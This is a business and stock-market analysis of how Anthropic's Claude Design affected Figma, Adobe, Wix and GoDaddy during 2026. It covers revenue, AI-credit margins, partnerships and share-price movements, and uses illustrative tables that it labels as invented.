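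Figma's filings support the premise. Figma said in its prospectus that two-thirds of its more than 13 million monthly users in early 2025, or nearly nine million people, were not designers. Alderson cites a finer breakdown from the same filing of 33 percent designers, 30 percent developers and 37 percent everyone else. Non-designers still made up about two-thirds of users at the end of the year.

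But these are shares of users, many of whom pay little or nothing. Suppose a customer has 100 users in the same proportions, and a Dev seat costs half as much as a Full seat and a Collab seat a tenth as much. Suppose also that 20 of the 37 other users only view files, which is free. The prices and the number of viewers are made up for illustration.

| Group | Users | Seat | Price (Full seat = 1) | Revenue |
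|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 33 | Full | 1 | 33 |
| Developers | 30 | Dev | 0.5 | 15 |
| Others who pay | 17 | Collab | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Others who only view | 20 | Viewer | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **49.7** |

Figma would lose 3 percent of its revenue from this customer if every manager and marketer left, and 30 percent if the developers left.

The bigger risk is to Figma's growth. Figma Make, which turns prompts into prototypes, comes with the Full seat, according to the annual report. Figma told investors in February that non-designers created nearly 60 percent of all Make files in 2025. If ten of the 17 Collab users in the example upgraded to Full seats to use Make, revenue from the customer would rise by 18 percent. Claude Design gives those ten people another way to make a prototype, so Figma could lose the upgrades without losing the customer. Almost all of Figma's market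 value in April depended on growth of this kind.

### A rival that is also a supplier

A company that already pays for Claude gets Claude Design at no extra charge, so an employee can try it without asking for a budget. Figma already had a free competitor, Google's Stitch. Figma's shares fell 8.8 percent in one day after Google updated Stitch in March, according to The Next Web. Yet Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, told analysts in May that, as far as he could tell, Stitch had not hindered Figma.

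However, Claude Design has usage limits, and a team that designs all day may have to pay for more, whereas moving a button by hand in Figma incurs no AI charge. Field said on the same call that customers had first felt they had to use AI, then ranked employees by how much they used it, and were now starting to set limits because the bills were large (Figma, 2026).

Alderson's second argument is that Figma is paying its own competitor. Anthropic advertises that its Opus 4.6 model generates prototypes in Figma Make. Alderson found that Make was using an older model, Sonnet 4.5, on at least one account, while Claude Design ran on the newer Opus 4.7. Figma may use different models for different tasks or customers, but someone comparing the two products that week could easily have seen worse results from Figma just because of the older model.

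As Figma's supplier, Anthropic also has a cost advantage. At Opus 4.7's list price, Figma would pay $3 for a prototype that takes 400,000 input tokens ($2) and 40,000 output tokens ($1). If running the model costs Anthropic half the list price, the same prototype would cost it $1.50, so it could charge customers less than Figma pays for the AI alone. Anthropic can also see how quickly Figma's orders are growing.

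When Anthropic is short of chips, every prototype made in Claude Design uses capacity that it could have sold to a customer like Figma for $3. The real cost is then closer to $3 than to $1.50, so Alderson overstates the case in calling this computing almost free for Anthropic. Programming or research may also be a better use of the chips. A shortage could still hurt Figma more than Anthropic. Figma warned in its annual report that model suppliers might run short of capacity and serve other customers first.

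Figma can buy AI models from several suppliers. Praveer Melwani, its chief financial officer, said in May that Figma could send simple requests to cheaper models and was training its own models on design work. Google is an obvious alternative to Anthropic, but it makes Stitch, a rival design tool, so Figma would still be paying a competitor.

Anthropic does not seem to have special design technology. Valiukas, in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, inspected the data passing between Claude Design and a web browser. The product consisted of a general Claude model with 30,240 characters of instructions, 55 tools, and a second agent to check the work. Valiukas concluded that a user could get most of the same output from Claude Code with good enough instructions. Figma could build something similar with the same model, but so could any start-up, which would push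 down the price of simple design work.

### Do teams still need a design file?

A more radical fear was that product teams would "skip the canvas entirely", in the words of PYMNTS's *After Claude Design Launched, Figma Raised Its Full-Year Outlook*. The canvas is the shared workspace where Figma's users lay out screens. If AI can write a working page from a team's description, the team may not need to draw the screens first.

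Field answers that when anyone can produce software cheaply, good design makes a product stand out. The Next Web points out that AI is making design cheaper too. Both can be true, because a company may soon pay almost nothing for the design of a plain settings page but still pay well for the main screens of its app. Figma's revenue would then depend on how much of its customers' work is of each kind, which Figma does not publish.

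As evidence, Field cited a Google team that designs AI agents for businesses. The team said Figma gave it a level of detail "not possible with vibe coding". Vibe coding means describing software to an AI and letting it write the code. Figma chose the quotation, so it is not impartial evidence, but the team used Figma even though it could have used Stitch for free.

Usage figures also suggest that people combine the two methods. More than 80 percent of Make users with Full seats also used Figma Design in the first quarter of 2026. But these users had already paid for both, and the figure excludes anyone who made a prototype elsewhere and never opened Figma. The quarter also ended 17 days before Anthropic launched Claude Design. When an analyst asked in May whether competition had changed anything since, Field replied that the call was about the first quarter.

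Figma's annual report raises a more distant risk. If people ask an AI assistant to book a flight instead of using the airline's app, companies may need fewer screens. That would reduce demand for interface design, whichever tool designers use.

### What could keep teams on Figma

In May, Field named three advantages Figma has over competitors. Many people can work on its canvas at once without slowing it down, which is hard to engineer. A customer's files hold years of decisions about how its product should look and work, which an AI can draw on. Users can also switch between prompting, writing code and moving things by hand.

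Alderson thinks the first matters less when a person's main collaborator is an AI agent. That may be true for a marketer making slides alone, but it is less convincing for a team of designers, programmers and managers who have to agree on a checkout page.

The second advantage has weakened. Claude Design can learn a company's colours, typefaces and buttons from its existing files, and Figma had warned shareholders that AI might make it easier to recreate a design system on another platform. But a copied design system does not include the comments and earlier versions that explain why the team rejected other designs. Losing these would matter most to large, long-standing customers, which also pay Figma the most.

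As for the third, Anthropic has narrowed the gap since June by letting users drag and resize elements.

Large customers also have contracts and security requirements that make it slow for them to switch. Figma is authorised to sell to US federal agencies, and one big technology company signed an agreement in early 2026 for more than 35,000 paid seats. But Alderson notes that Claude already has some of the security features large companies require, such as company-wide sign-on.

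Figma's AI credits provide the best early evidence on whether heavy AI users were leaving. Figma began enforcing its credit limits on 18 March. By the end of April, more than 75 percent of users on its two largest plans who had previously been over the limit were still using credits, and more than 95 percent of those were still active in Figma. This period includes the first two weeks of Claude Design. It is too short to show whether customers would cancel an annual contract, but users did not suddenly leave in large numbers.

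Barchart, summarising Bank of America research, reports this as 75 percent of enterprise customers buying extra credits. But Figma's figure covers only users who had already exceeded the limit, and it measures credit use rather than purchases. Bank of America still had a reasonable argument for recommending the shares, which was that people who generate more designs with AI need somewhere to compare and discuss them.

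Figma runs a server that lets outside AI agents read and edit Figma files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Figma reports that among customers spending more than $100,000 a year, those using the server added Full seats about 70 percent faster than the rest. But a company that is hiring designers and programmers is more likely to try new features, so the server may not have caused the growth.

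Alderson admits that the prediction could be wrong and would rather own shares in Figma than in most of its competitors.

### Adobe

Claude Design poses little threat to Adobe's professional products. It has no image model and cannot edit video, so photographers and video editors cannot use it in place of Photoshop or Premiere. Adobe also trains its own Firefly image models on pictures it has the right to use, which matters to companies worried about copyright claims over their advertisements.

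Adobe is more at risk of losing customers for Express, its simpler program for social media posts, flyers and presentations. Express and Claude Design both serve people who rarely need Photoshop's precision.

On 15 April, the day after The Information's report, Adobe (2026) announced the Firefly AI Assistant. Users describe the result they want, and the assistant carries out the steps in Photoshop and Adobe's other programs. Firefly also offers more than 30 AI models for making images and video, so Adobe depends less on any one supplier than Figma does. If one developer raises its prices, Adobe can steer users towards another's models.

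Adobe also sells marketing software that large companies build into their own systems, often with outside help. Adobe (2026) listed six advertising groups and nine consulting and technology firms, including WPP, Accenture and IBM, that were offering services based on its AI. To win those customers, Anthropic would have to replace the marketing software as well as Adobe's design tools.

The larger danger for Adobe is that AI reduces the number of people who edit pictures for a living, and so the number of seats Adobe can sell. Image models from Google, OpenAI and others could do that without Anthropic. This is closer to the concern behind the neutral rating that the brokerage BTIG gave Adobe on 13 April. According to AllMind's *BTIG initiates Adobe stock coverage with neutral rating on AI concerns*, BTIG thought AI had made the long-term future of creative software uncertain, along with Adobe's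 revenue and profit margins. Adobe's operating margin was 37 percent, so it had a lot of profit to lose if competition forced prices down. BTIG published its rating the day before The Information's report, so its doubts had nothing to do with the new tool.

Adobe is also competing for Figma's customers. In September it invited Figma users to test Project Oasis, a browser-based graphic design tool that uses AI to follow a company's brand, according to Insider Monkey's *Adobe Is Inviting Figma Users to Test a New AI Design Tool*. A company that leaves Figma might go to Adobe instead of Anthropic.

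### Wix and GoDaddy

Vibe coding was already replacing some of what Wix does, according to Ynetnews' *Behind the plunge*. Someone starting a small business can ask an AI to build a website instead of choosing a Wix template.

Nir Zohar, Wix's president, argued on the company's results call in May that building a site is the easy part. "The real complexity begins the moment you hit publish," he said, according to Barchart. A restaurant needs its booking page to work on a Saturday night, and a shop has to take payments and issue refunds, but Claude Design only makes the pages.

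This protects Wix's existing customer base better than its supply of new customers. A shop with three years of orders on Wix has good reason to stay, but someone who hasn't opened yet has nothing to move. Wix always needs new customers because small businesses often close. An AI company could also offer hosting and payments through partners instead of building them itself.

Wix responded earlier than most, buying Base44, which builds working apps from written descriptions, in June 2025. By May 2026, Base44's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had reached $150 million, according to Calcalist. That is about 7 percent of Wix's total. But Ratner points out that Base44 uses Claude, through Amazon's cloud service, every time a user enters a prompt. Wix therefore has the same problem as Figma in the product meant to protect it from AI. It is also developing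 its own model.

Avishai Abrahami, Wix's chief executive, thinks investors have misunderstood the company. In July he appeared on 20VC's *Avishai Abrahami* (2026), a podcast episode on whether the stock market was valuing Wix's original business at less than zero. Wix was then worth about $2.1 billion, or 14 times Base44's recurring revenue. Leaving aside Wix's cash and debts, the original business would be worth nothing only if Base44 was worth 14 times its revenue. At ten times revenue, roughly what investors paid for Figma in April, Base44 would be worth $1.5 billion. That would leave $0.6 billion for the original business, a very low price for nearly $2 billion in yearly revenue. Ten times may be too high given Base44's computing costs, and a lower multiple would leave more for the original business.

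In September, Wix's managers also rejected the idea that AI would make websites redundant, according to AllMind's *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) Presents at Citi's 2026 Global TMT Conference Transcript*. They argued that vibe coding was leading people to create more websites and apps. If so, GoDaddy's domain business might grow too, since many new sites need a web address whoever designs them. Its website builder, however, faces the same competition as Wix's. The main risk to the domain business is that an AI company sells addresses itself or sends its users to a cheaper registrar.

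### Do partnerships with Anthropic protect them?

The table lists the main links between Anthropic and the design companies, including Canva.

| Company | Link | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Figma | Code to Canvas, February 2026 | Bring a screen built in Claude Code into Figma and edit it there |
| Figma | Claude models in Figma Make | Generate a prototype without leaving Figma |
| Canva | Export from Claude Design, 17 April | Start a design with Claude and finish it in Canva |
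| Adobe | Connector for Claude, 28 April | Use tools from Photoshop, Illustrator and other programs in a Claude conversation |
| Adobe | Export from Claude Design, 17 June | Finish a design in Adobe Express |
| Wix | Claude models in Base44 | Build an app from a description |
| Wix | Connector for Claude Design, June | Link Claude Design to Wix |

Figma's experience suggests that these links offer little protection. The company already had a link with Claude Code when Anthropic launched Claude Design in April. In February, Field had told the newsletter Sources that the link was "pretty much purely organic", as engineers at the two companies had talked and the marketing teams became involved later. He expected Figma to gain from better models and wanted similar links with other coding tools.

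Field was angry, at least in private. On 20 April he told an invited audience that Anthropic's people "were not consistently candid in their communications", according to *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026). OpenAI's board had used almost the same words when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. But Field spoke warmly of Mike Krieger, who had left Figma's board the week before and who co-led the Anthropic team that developed the tool.

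By May, Field was more measured in public. He said Figma could not dismiss Anthropic, because Anthropic could train its own models and build products around them, but that it was also doing many things and might not stay focused on design. Melwani gave Reuters much the same assessment, according to Quartz (2026).

Canva, by contrast, praised Claude Design at its launch. Canva's design engine probably turns Claude's designs into files that Canva users can edit. The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership* says the engine generates Claude Design's output, but this probably overstates Canva's part, because Anthropic's launch post mentions Canva only as a place to send finished work. Anthropic presented the tool as a complement to products like Canva, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic launches Claude Design, and it's trying to work with Canva*.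 Alderson found Canva's support odd and thought Canva was even more vulnerable to the tool than Figma was.

Adobe chose to cooperate the day after its shares fell. Nellis (2026) reported in *Adobe releases AI assistant for creative tools* that Adobe would make its new assistant work with Claude. Adobe launched its connector two weeks later (Adobe, 2026) and added the export to Express in June (Adobe, 2026). Adobe has similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it would lose less than a smaller company would if Anthropic ended its arrangement with Adobe.

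With most of these links, the user starts in Claude and finishes in the other company's software. That gives Adobe or Canva a chance to win a user it might never have reached. But Anthropic controls the first step, and the user can just as easily choose a different program for the last one. Anthropic can also take over more of the finishing work, as it did when it improved manual editing in June.

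Refusing to cooperate would probably be worse. If people are going to start their designs in Claude anyway, a company without a link sends them to its competitors. The links are also useful to Anthropic because Claude Design's own finishing tools are limited. Until those tools improve, Anthropic has little reason to remove the links.

### Investors who thought the fears were overdone

Thoma Bravo, one of the most prominent buyers of software companies, thought investors were selling good and bad ones alike. The American private equity firm tries to make the companies it buys more profitable and later sells them. Holden Spaht, a managing partner, called the February sell-off a possible "exceptional buying opportunity" in Bloomberg's *Thoma Bravo Seeks Software Bargains in Ongoing SaaSpocalypse* (2026). The day after The Information's report, the firm's founder, Orlando Bravo, said there were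 "incredible buying opportunities", according to Semafor's *Tech dealmaker Orlando Bravo bullish on SaaS companies using AI* (2026).

Thoma Bravo, which managed $183 billion, had an interest in saying so. Low prices help it buy companies, but it already owns many and needs later buyers to pay well for them. Its investors would also want to hear that the software companies in its funds were safe. Still, it was willing to invest based on that view.

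Bravo favored only software companies that led a particular field and had managers who knew it well and were already using AI to grow faster. He said software companies that were not yet profitable might not survive. His example of a safe company was Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes software for pilots and airlines and has aviation knowledge that a general AI company lacks.

By those standards, Adobe looks fairly safe, because it leads in professional image editing and is very profitable. Figma leads in interface design but was still losing money once share-based pay is counted. Design is also much easier for an AI company to learn than aviation, since its own employees design screens every day, and Parrott built the first version of Claude Design for that work.

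Bravo later declared the "SaaSpocalypse" over and said about half of the new revenue at his companies came from AI products, according to The Next Web's *A $200bn software investor declares the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ over. Not everyone is convinced*. Analysts who followed Figma were more cautious. Most of their questions in May were about competition or making money from AI, and Constellation Research's *Figma makes its AI case as it gains wallet share* called Anthropic the elephant in the room.

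## What have the companies' results and share prices shown since?

Figma's revenue grew faster in the quarter when Claude Design came out than in the quarter before. Growth slowed in the autumn, but Figma still expects more revenue in 2026 than it forecast in February. Its profit margins have narrowed because AI models cost a lot to run, and its shares fell after both the August and the November results. The shares were back at their mid-April price on 16 November, then fell 11 percent by the end of the month. Adobe's shares fell well below their mid-April price but had recovered to it by early October. Wix had the worst spring of the three, partly because of its share buyback.

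### Figma's sales after the launch

Figma (2026) published its first-quarter results on 14 May, but that quarter had ended before Anthropic launched Claude Design. The second-quarter results, announced on 5 August, were the first that could show the launch's effect. Revenue grew 48 percent that quarter, up from 46 percent in the first (Figma, 2026). In the third quarter it grew 43 percent to $391.4 million, according to Quartr's *Figma Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

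The table compares these quarters with the last quarter of 2025. The customer growth figures for the third quarter come from the company's quarterly report, as quoted by Equibles (2026), a data service for investors. The gross margins are adjusted figures that exclude share-based pay.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $303.8 million | $333.4 million | $370.1 million | $391.4 million |
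| Growth on a year earlier | 40% | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 11% | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| Net dollar retention | 136% | 139% | 136% | 131% |
| Growth in customers paying over $10,000 a year | 32% | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| Growth in customers paying over $100,000 a year | 46% | 48% | 46% | 36% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 86% | 82% | 85% | 82% |
| Free cash flow margin | 13% | 27% | 14% | 11% |

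The second-quarter column shows no sign that customers were leaving for Anthropic. In the third quarter, revenue still rose, but every other measure in the table was weaker. Net dollar retention was still high at 131 percent, down from 139 percent six months earlier.

An earlier sign of this slowdown appeared in the August accounts. Many customers pay for a year in advance, and Figma records the part it has not yet earned as deferred revenue. Adding the quarter's change in deferred revenue to revenue shows roughly how much Figma billed. By that measure, billings grew 44 percent in the first quarter but only 34 percent in the second, when reported revenue growth was still rising. Customers may have been signing smaller contracts, or paying for AI credits as they used them instead of in advance.

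Figma nevertheless raised its forecast for the year three times.

| Date of forecast | 2026 revenue (midpoint) | Growth | Adjusted operating income (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $1,370 million | 30% | $105 million |
| 14 May | $1,425 million | 35% | $130 million |
| 5 August | $1,465 million | 39% | $130 million |
| 4 November | $1,498 million | 42% | $160.5 million |

Figma's February forecast implied revenue of about $1.05 billion over the last three quarters of the year. Figma now expects about $1.16 billion for the same nine months, 10 percent more, and Claude Design was on the market for nearly all of them. Anyone who thought in April that Anthropic would quickly shrink Figma's business was wrong, though sales might have grown faster without Claude Design.

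Figma forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $402 million to $404 million, which would be growth of 33 percent. The forecast probably overstates the slowdown, because revenue beat the middle of the range by 3.7 to 6 percent for each of Figma's last four quarterly forecasts, according to Equibles. If revenue beats the forecast by a similar margin again, growth will be between 38 and 41 percent.

### AI credits and the cost of running models

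Until Figma began enforcing its credit limits on 18 March, heavy users of Figma Make paid nothing extra, though every prompt cost the company money. In its first-quarter *Prepared Remarks*, Figma (2026) told analysts that giving customers access to more capable models had kept them using the product but lowered the gross margin to 82 percent.

A made-up customer shows how credits change the accounts. The amounts below are invented, but they produce margins like Figma's.

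| | Seats only | AI included free | Credits sold | More credits, same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $120 | $120 |
| Cost of serving the seats | $8 | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Cost of running AI models | — | $10 | $10 | $14 |
| Gross profit | $92 | $82 | $102 | $98 |
| Gross margin | 92% | 82% | 85% | 82% |

When Figma charges for credits, its margin stays well below the old 92 percent, but it earns more from the customer than it did before AI. Giving the customer more credits for the same money reduces that gain.

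Figma's cost of revenue fell from $68.7 million to $60.5 million in the second quarter, the first full quarter with paid credits, even though the company sold more. Costs rose sharply again in the third quarter. Revenue grew by $21.3 million from the previous quarter and adjusted cost of revenue grew by $14.2 million, so two-thirds of the extra revenue went on providing the service.

Figma accepted some of this on purpose. In November it gave customers more AI credits at the same price, and its chief financial officer, Praveer Melwani, said this might hold back revenue in the short run, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). Asked in an interview three weeks earlier whether the gross margin would ever return to the low 90s, Melwani said "I don't know" and added that it was not the thing to focus on. KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform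 willing to put margins on the line*, which carried the interview, describes Figma's bet that cheap AI will bring in more users now and that it can raise prices later.

Whether that works depends partly on competitors. Melwani also said the spending would help Figma compete with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer who can make a prototype in Claude Design within an existing subscription will not pay much to make it in Figma, which limits how far Figma can raise prices later. Some of the harm from Anthropic may already be in Figma's accounts, as generous credits and a lower margin rather than lost sales.

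Figma's best option is to make AI cheaper to run. In the third quarter its own model handled twice its earlier share of the work, EconoTimes reports. Users also undid the AI's changes less often. If Figma can use its own models instead of Anthropic's for routine jobs, it can give away more credits without losing money on them. In November it raised its forecast for operating income, and Quartr attributes part of the increase to cheaper AI, which suggests that the savings have begun to help.

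It is hard to say how much money the credits bring in because the May and August results announcements give no separate figure for them. More than 80 percent of customers paying over $10,000 a year were using credits weekly by the end of June, but Figma takes that figure from the best week of the quarter, and customers can use the credits that come with a seat without buying more. Figma (2026) told analysts in August that a core group of users accounted for much of the use. Its strongest example is a payments company that raised its credit commitment nearly eightfold in five months. Jadeja (2026), in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI*, takes this as a sign of what other customers will do, but companies naturally pick their best examples for investors, so this customer may not be typical.

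### Share-based pay and an activist investor

On 28 May, two weeks after the first-quarter results, the activist investor Findell made demands of Figma. Activist investors buy shares in a company and press its managers for changes they think will raise the share price.

Figma paid its staff $169 million in shares in the first quarter, equal to half its revenue, and $148 million in the second. Its adjusted profit excludes this expense. With it included, Figma lost $142 million in the first quarter, $112 million in the second and $81 million in the third. The losses are shrinking, but shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company each year because the number of shares is growing. It rose from 521.7 million in February to 535.6 million in November.

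Although this is unrelated to Claude Design, it makes Figma's shares more sensitive to bad news, because the profits that would justify their price are still some way off.

### Why did Figma's shares fall after good results?

The shares rose at first, from $19.41 at the close on 5 May (Twelve Data, 2026) to about $21.30 by 27 May, two weeks after the first-quarter results.

In August, Figma reported its fastest growth of the year and raised its forecast, but its shares fell about 16 percent in after-hours trading. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributes the fall to the cost of building and running AI. That is only partly right, because share-based pay distorts the comparison with 2025. Figma recorded very little of this pay before it listed at the end of July 2025, so almost every expense in its accounts seems to have risen sharply since.

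| Second quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Increase | Increase without share-based pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $249.6 million | $370.1 million | 48% | 48% |
| Cost of revenue | $27.9 million | $60.5 million | 117% | 111% |
| Research and development | $83.1 million | $167.3 million | 101% | 37% |
| Sales and marketing | $97.7 million | $154.9 million | 58% | 40% |
| General and administrative | $38.9 million | $104.7 million | 169% | 4% |

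Excluding share-based pay, the cost of providing the service was the only expense that grew faster than revenue. Running AI models was expensive, but spending on building AI products fell as a share of revenue from a year earlier.

In November Figma again beat analysts' estimates, but this time the shares fell 7 percent after hours. Jadeja thinks investors were looking at the gross margin and the slower growth forecast for the fourth quarter. The forecast alone is a weak explanation, since Figma forecast growth of 33 percent and analysts had expected only 28. The margin is a better explanation. It had recovered in the second quarter, when Figma began charging for credits, but then fell back to 82 percent, which cast doubt on whether the charges would fix it. Investors also learned that Figma was about to give away more credits.

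The next day, Thursday 5 November, was much worse for Figma's shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) puts them at $18.73 at 2 p.m., down 10.4 percent from the day's opening price of $20.90. But they had already dropped by the open. EconoTimes, citing CNBC, puts Figma's loss for the year at about 41 percent by Wednesday's close, which implies a closing price of about $22 and a fall of about 15 percent from then to 2 p.m. on Thursday.

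Much of the fall in Figma's shares came from a fall in the wider market. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). If Figma's shares usually move twice as far as the market, as the earlier calculation for 14 April assumed, that would account for a fall of almost 9 percent. The remaining 6 percent or so is close to the 7 percent they had lost the evening before, when the only news was Figma's results.

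The market fell just after Democrats won the midterm elections. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) describes investors worrying about the future of data centres and the AI boom. Traders had sold Figma in April because AI seemed to be getting too good, but in November they sold it with everything else on a day when they feared AI's growth might be held back. If Figma's main problem were competition from AI companies, trouble for those companies should have been mildly good news for Figma. But in a rout, investors sell volatile shares first, before considering the reasons.

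Other software companies had similar experiences. ServiceNow's shares fell 27 percent in late October after it raised its forecast for the year but reported adjusted earnings two cents a share below estimates.

Figma closed at $19.41 again on 16 November, then fell to $17.22 by the 28th. It published no quarterly results in between. Movements like this are common for the company. Equibles puts the annualised volatility of its shares at 76 percent, or about 4.8 percent a day, almost the same as before the April report. Jadeja's model gives the shares a value of $27.86 and a buy rating. Nine of the 15 analysts counted in the same article recommend only holding them.

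### Adobe

Adobe's sales growth has barely changed. Revenue grew 12.9 percent from a year earlier, according to Equibles (2026), compared with 12 percent in the quarter to February. The newer figure includes the sales of any companies Adobe has bought since, so the underlying growth may be no faster. Either way, Adobe's customers did not cut their spending in the first months after Claude Design launched.

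The shares still did poorly over the summer. In June, Adobe's shares fell 9 percent after it announced its second-quarter results and the departure of its finance chief. That was nearly five times their fall on 14 April and about four times their typical daily movement before the report of Anthropic's design tool.

Investors got two pieces of news at once, so it is hard to know which caused the fall. A finance chief's departure worries shareholders who already suspect that growth is about to slow, because a finance chief knows more than almost anyone about next year's sales, though some leave simply for a better job. Adobe was also looking for a new chief executive, and in September it chose an insider. An insider is more likely to continue the present plan of putting AI into Photoshop and Adobe's other programs, whereas an outsider might have been more willing to cut prices or move away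 from per-seat pricing.

The shares' lowest close was $193.41, 19 percent below their price before The Information's report. They had recovered to $237.69 by 2 October.

Adobe has also been buying back its shares. The number outstanding fell from about 404 million in April to 389 million in early October, which raises earnings per share by nearly 4 percent even if total profit stays the same. Adobe's shareholders, unlike Figma's, therefore own a growing part of the company. Yet the share price fell relative to earnings, from 14.2 times the past year's earnings at the start of April to about 13 times in October. Short sellers meanwhile increased their bets against Adobe from about 3 percent of its freely traded shares to 4.8 percent.

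Adobe's next results are due around 10 December 2026. The most useful numbers will be its sales to business professionals and consumers, the customers most likely to find Claude Design good enough.

### Wix and GoDaddy

Wix's shares fell 31 percent in the week of its first-quarter results in May, and analysts later downgraded them. In July the company was worth about $2.1 billion, or roughly $50 a share, compared with $63.84 a share on the day of The Information's report. The shares recovered in the autumn.

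The downgrades add little evidence. Analysts often lower a rating because the price has already fallen, and they read the same results as everyone else.

Competition from AI is an obvious explanation for the fall in May, but Wix had also made two expensive decisions of its own.

One was the buyback in April, when Wix spent about $1.6 billion on its own shares at $92 each. At the closing price on 14 April, they would have cost $1.1 billion. Shareholders who kept their shares therefore lost about $0.5 billion, or $12 for each share they still held. The buyback also left Wix with less cash or more debt just as investors were becoming nervous about its future.

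The buyback magnified the fall in May, as it had the rise on 20 April. With the old share count, the same loss would have cut the share price by about 22 percent instead of 31. Roughly a third of the percentage fall therefore came from the smaller share count, which will also have made the autumn recovery look stronger.

The other decision was to spend heavily on Base44, its AI app builder. The company pays for advertising now and hopes that the subscribers it attracts will stay. Its Super Bowl advertisements for Base44 and Wix Harmony cost about 5 percent of an ordinary quarter's revenue. Base44 is also likely to make less profit per dollar of sales than ordinary website subscriptions because of its AI costs.

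These causes should look different in the accounts. If AI tools are taking Wix's customers, fewer people will start new website subscriptions, and revenue from the original business will slow. Debt raises interest costs but doesn't affect sales. Spending on Base44 lowers the profit margin while revenue grows, so someone who looks only at profit can attribute the drop to competition. In a sense they would be right, since Wix might never have bought Base44 if customers were not turning to AI to build things. But this spending is a smaller problem than permanently losing customers, because Wix can stop it.

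GoDaddy's results are a poor test of the fear because a design tool threatens only its website builder, and growth in domain names and email could easily hide the loss of some builder customers.

### Prices since April

The table compares closing prices around the report with the lowest and latest prices since. Adobe's low is for the year to 2 October, and Figma's is for the year to 16 November. Wix's figure is an upper limit on its low, calculated from its market value in July. A dash marks an unconfirmed price.

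| | Adobe | Figma | Wix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report, 13 April | $240.11 | $19.17 | $66 to $67, estimated |
| After the report, 14 April | $235.66 | $18.41 | $63.84 |
| Lowest close | $193.41 | $16.84 | about $50 or less |
| Latest | $237.69 (2 October) | $17.22 (late November) | — |
| Latest, compared with 13 April | −1% | −10% | — |

Adobe's and Figma's shares both returned to their mid-April prices, but only Adobe's fell far below them in the meantime. Figma's lowest close was 12 percent below its price before the report, about as much as its shares can lose in a bad week. The lowest price Figma's shares reached during trading was $15.71.

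Figma's shares ended 2025 at about $37.40. They were down 49 percent for the year by 13 April and 48 percent by 16 November, so all of their net loss for the year to November came before The Information's report.

The next table compares Figma with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over different periods ending on 16 November. The figures come from Equibles.

| Period | Figma | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
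| Since the end of 2025 | −48.1% | +8.5% |
| Since 27 May | −9.0% | −1.4% |
| Since 19 October | −9.9% | −3.5% |

Since late May, Figma's shares have done 7.6 percentage points worse than the market. That gap is not meaningful for a share this volatile, though it would be for most large companies over half a year. A share with a volatility of 76 percent typically moves by about 52 percent over 120 trading days, far more than Figma's fall of 9 percent.

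Larger software companies also lagged the market. By mid-November, Salesforce's shares had fallen 19 percent since the start of the year, Shopify's 8 percent and SAP's 4 percent. So investors have been wary of software in general, but much more wary of Figma, which began the year with a much higher share price relative to its profits.

The amount investors will pay for each dollar of a company's sales can also change while its share price stays flat. On 13 April, Figma was worth about 7.3 times the revenue it then expected for 2026. It has since sold more than it forecast and raised its revenue forecast, but in late November it was worth 6.2 times the larger figure.

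### Do strong sales answer the fear?

In April, investors worried mostly about profits many years away, so two good quarters are weak evidence about whether they were right. Those distant profits make up most of a growing company's value.

A simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose an investor thought in April that there was a 30 percent chance AI would eventually put Figma into decline. Suppose also that a healthy Figma had a 90 percent chance of reporting sales this strong in 2026. If the decline would start only in the 2030s, sales now would look almost as good, with perhaps a 70 percent chance of results like these. After seeing them, the investor should lower the chance of decline from 30 percent to 25:

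(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.25

The results since April are strong evidence against a quick collapse, in which customers leave within months, but only weak evidence against a slow one. If a quick collapse gave Figma only a 20 percent chance of sales this good, the same calculation lowers the probability of one from 30 percent to 9. These percentages are invented to show the reasoning.

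Contracts also delay the evidence. If customers sign for a year and their renewal dates are spread evenly, only about 45 percent of them came up for renewal between the launch of Claude Design and the end of September. When Figma calculates net dollar retention, it assumes that any agreement ending in the next 12 months will be renewed on the same terms, so a customer who has already decided to leave in January counts in full until then.

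Of the third-quarter results, the slower growth in large customers fits the fear best. Alderson argued in April that developers and managers would stop adding seats before designers left. If that happened, companies would take longer to reach $100,000 a year, and the number of customers at that level would grow more slowly, as it did. But growth also slows at successful companies as they get bigger. Figma would have to publish separate seat numbers for designers, developers and everyone else to show which explanation is right.

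Share prices are low partly because investors fear AI, so the low prices don't confirm that fear. Investors who worry about AI sell, the price falls, and others take the lower price as a sign that something is wrong. A fall in Figma's price is evidence of a problem only if some sellers know something about its customers that isn't in the accounts. Share prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with competition, as they did during the November rout and after Wix's badly timed buyback.

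Jadeja puts Figma's shares at 38 times forecast earnings, which is not cheap. That price makes sense only if profits grow quickly for many years, so investors still expect Figma to do well and could be badly disappointed.

Adobe's shares cost about 8 times forecast earnings in late November, down from 9.2 times in early April. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the November price implies that profits will shrink by about 2.5 percent a year forever, while the April price implied a decline of less than 1 percent. Investors became more pessimistic about Adobe's distant future even as its sales kept growing by more than 10 percent. They may be right, but they would be too pessimistic even if profits only stayed level. Someone who bought at the November price would then earn 12.5 percent a year, provided Adobe could pay out all its forecast earnings.
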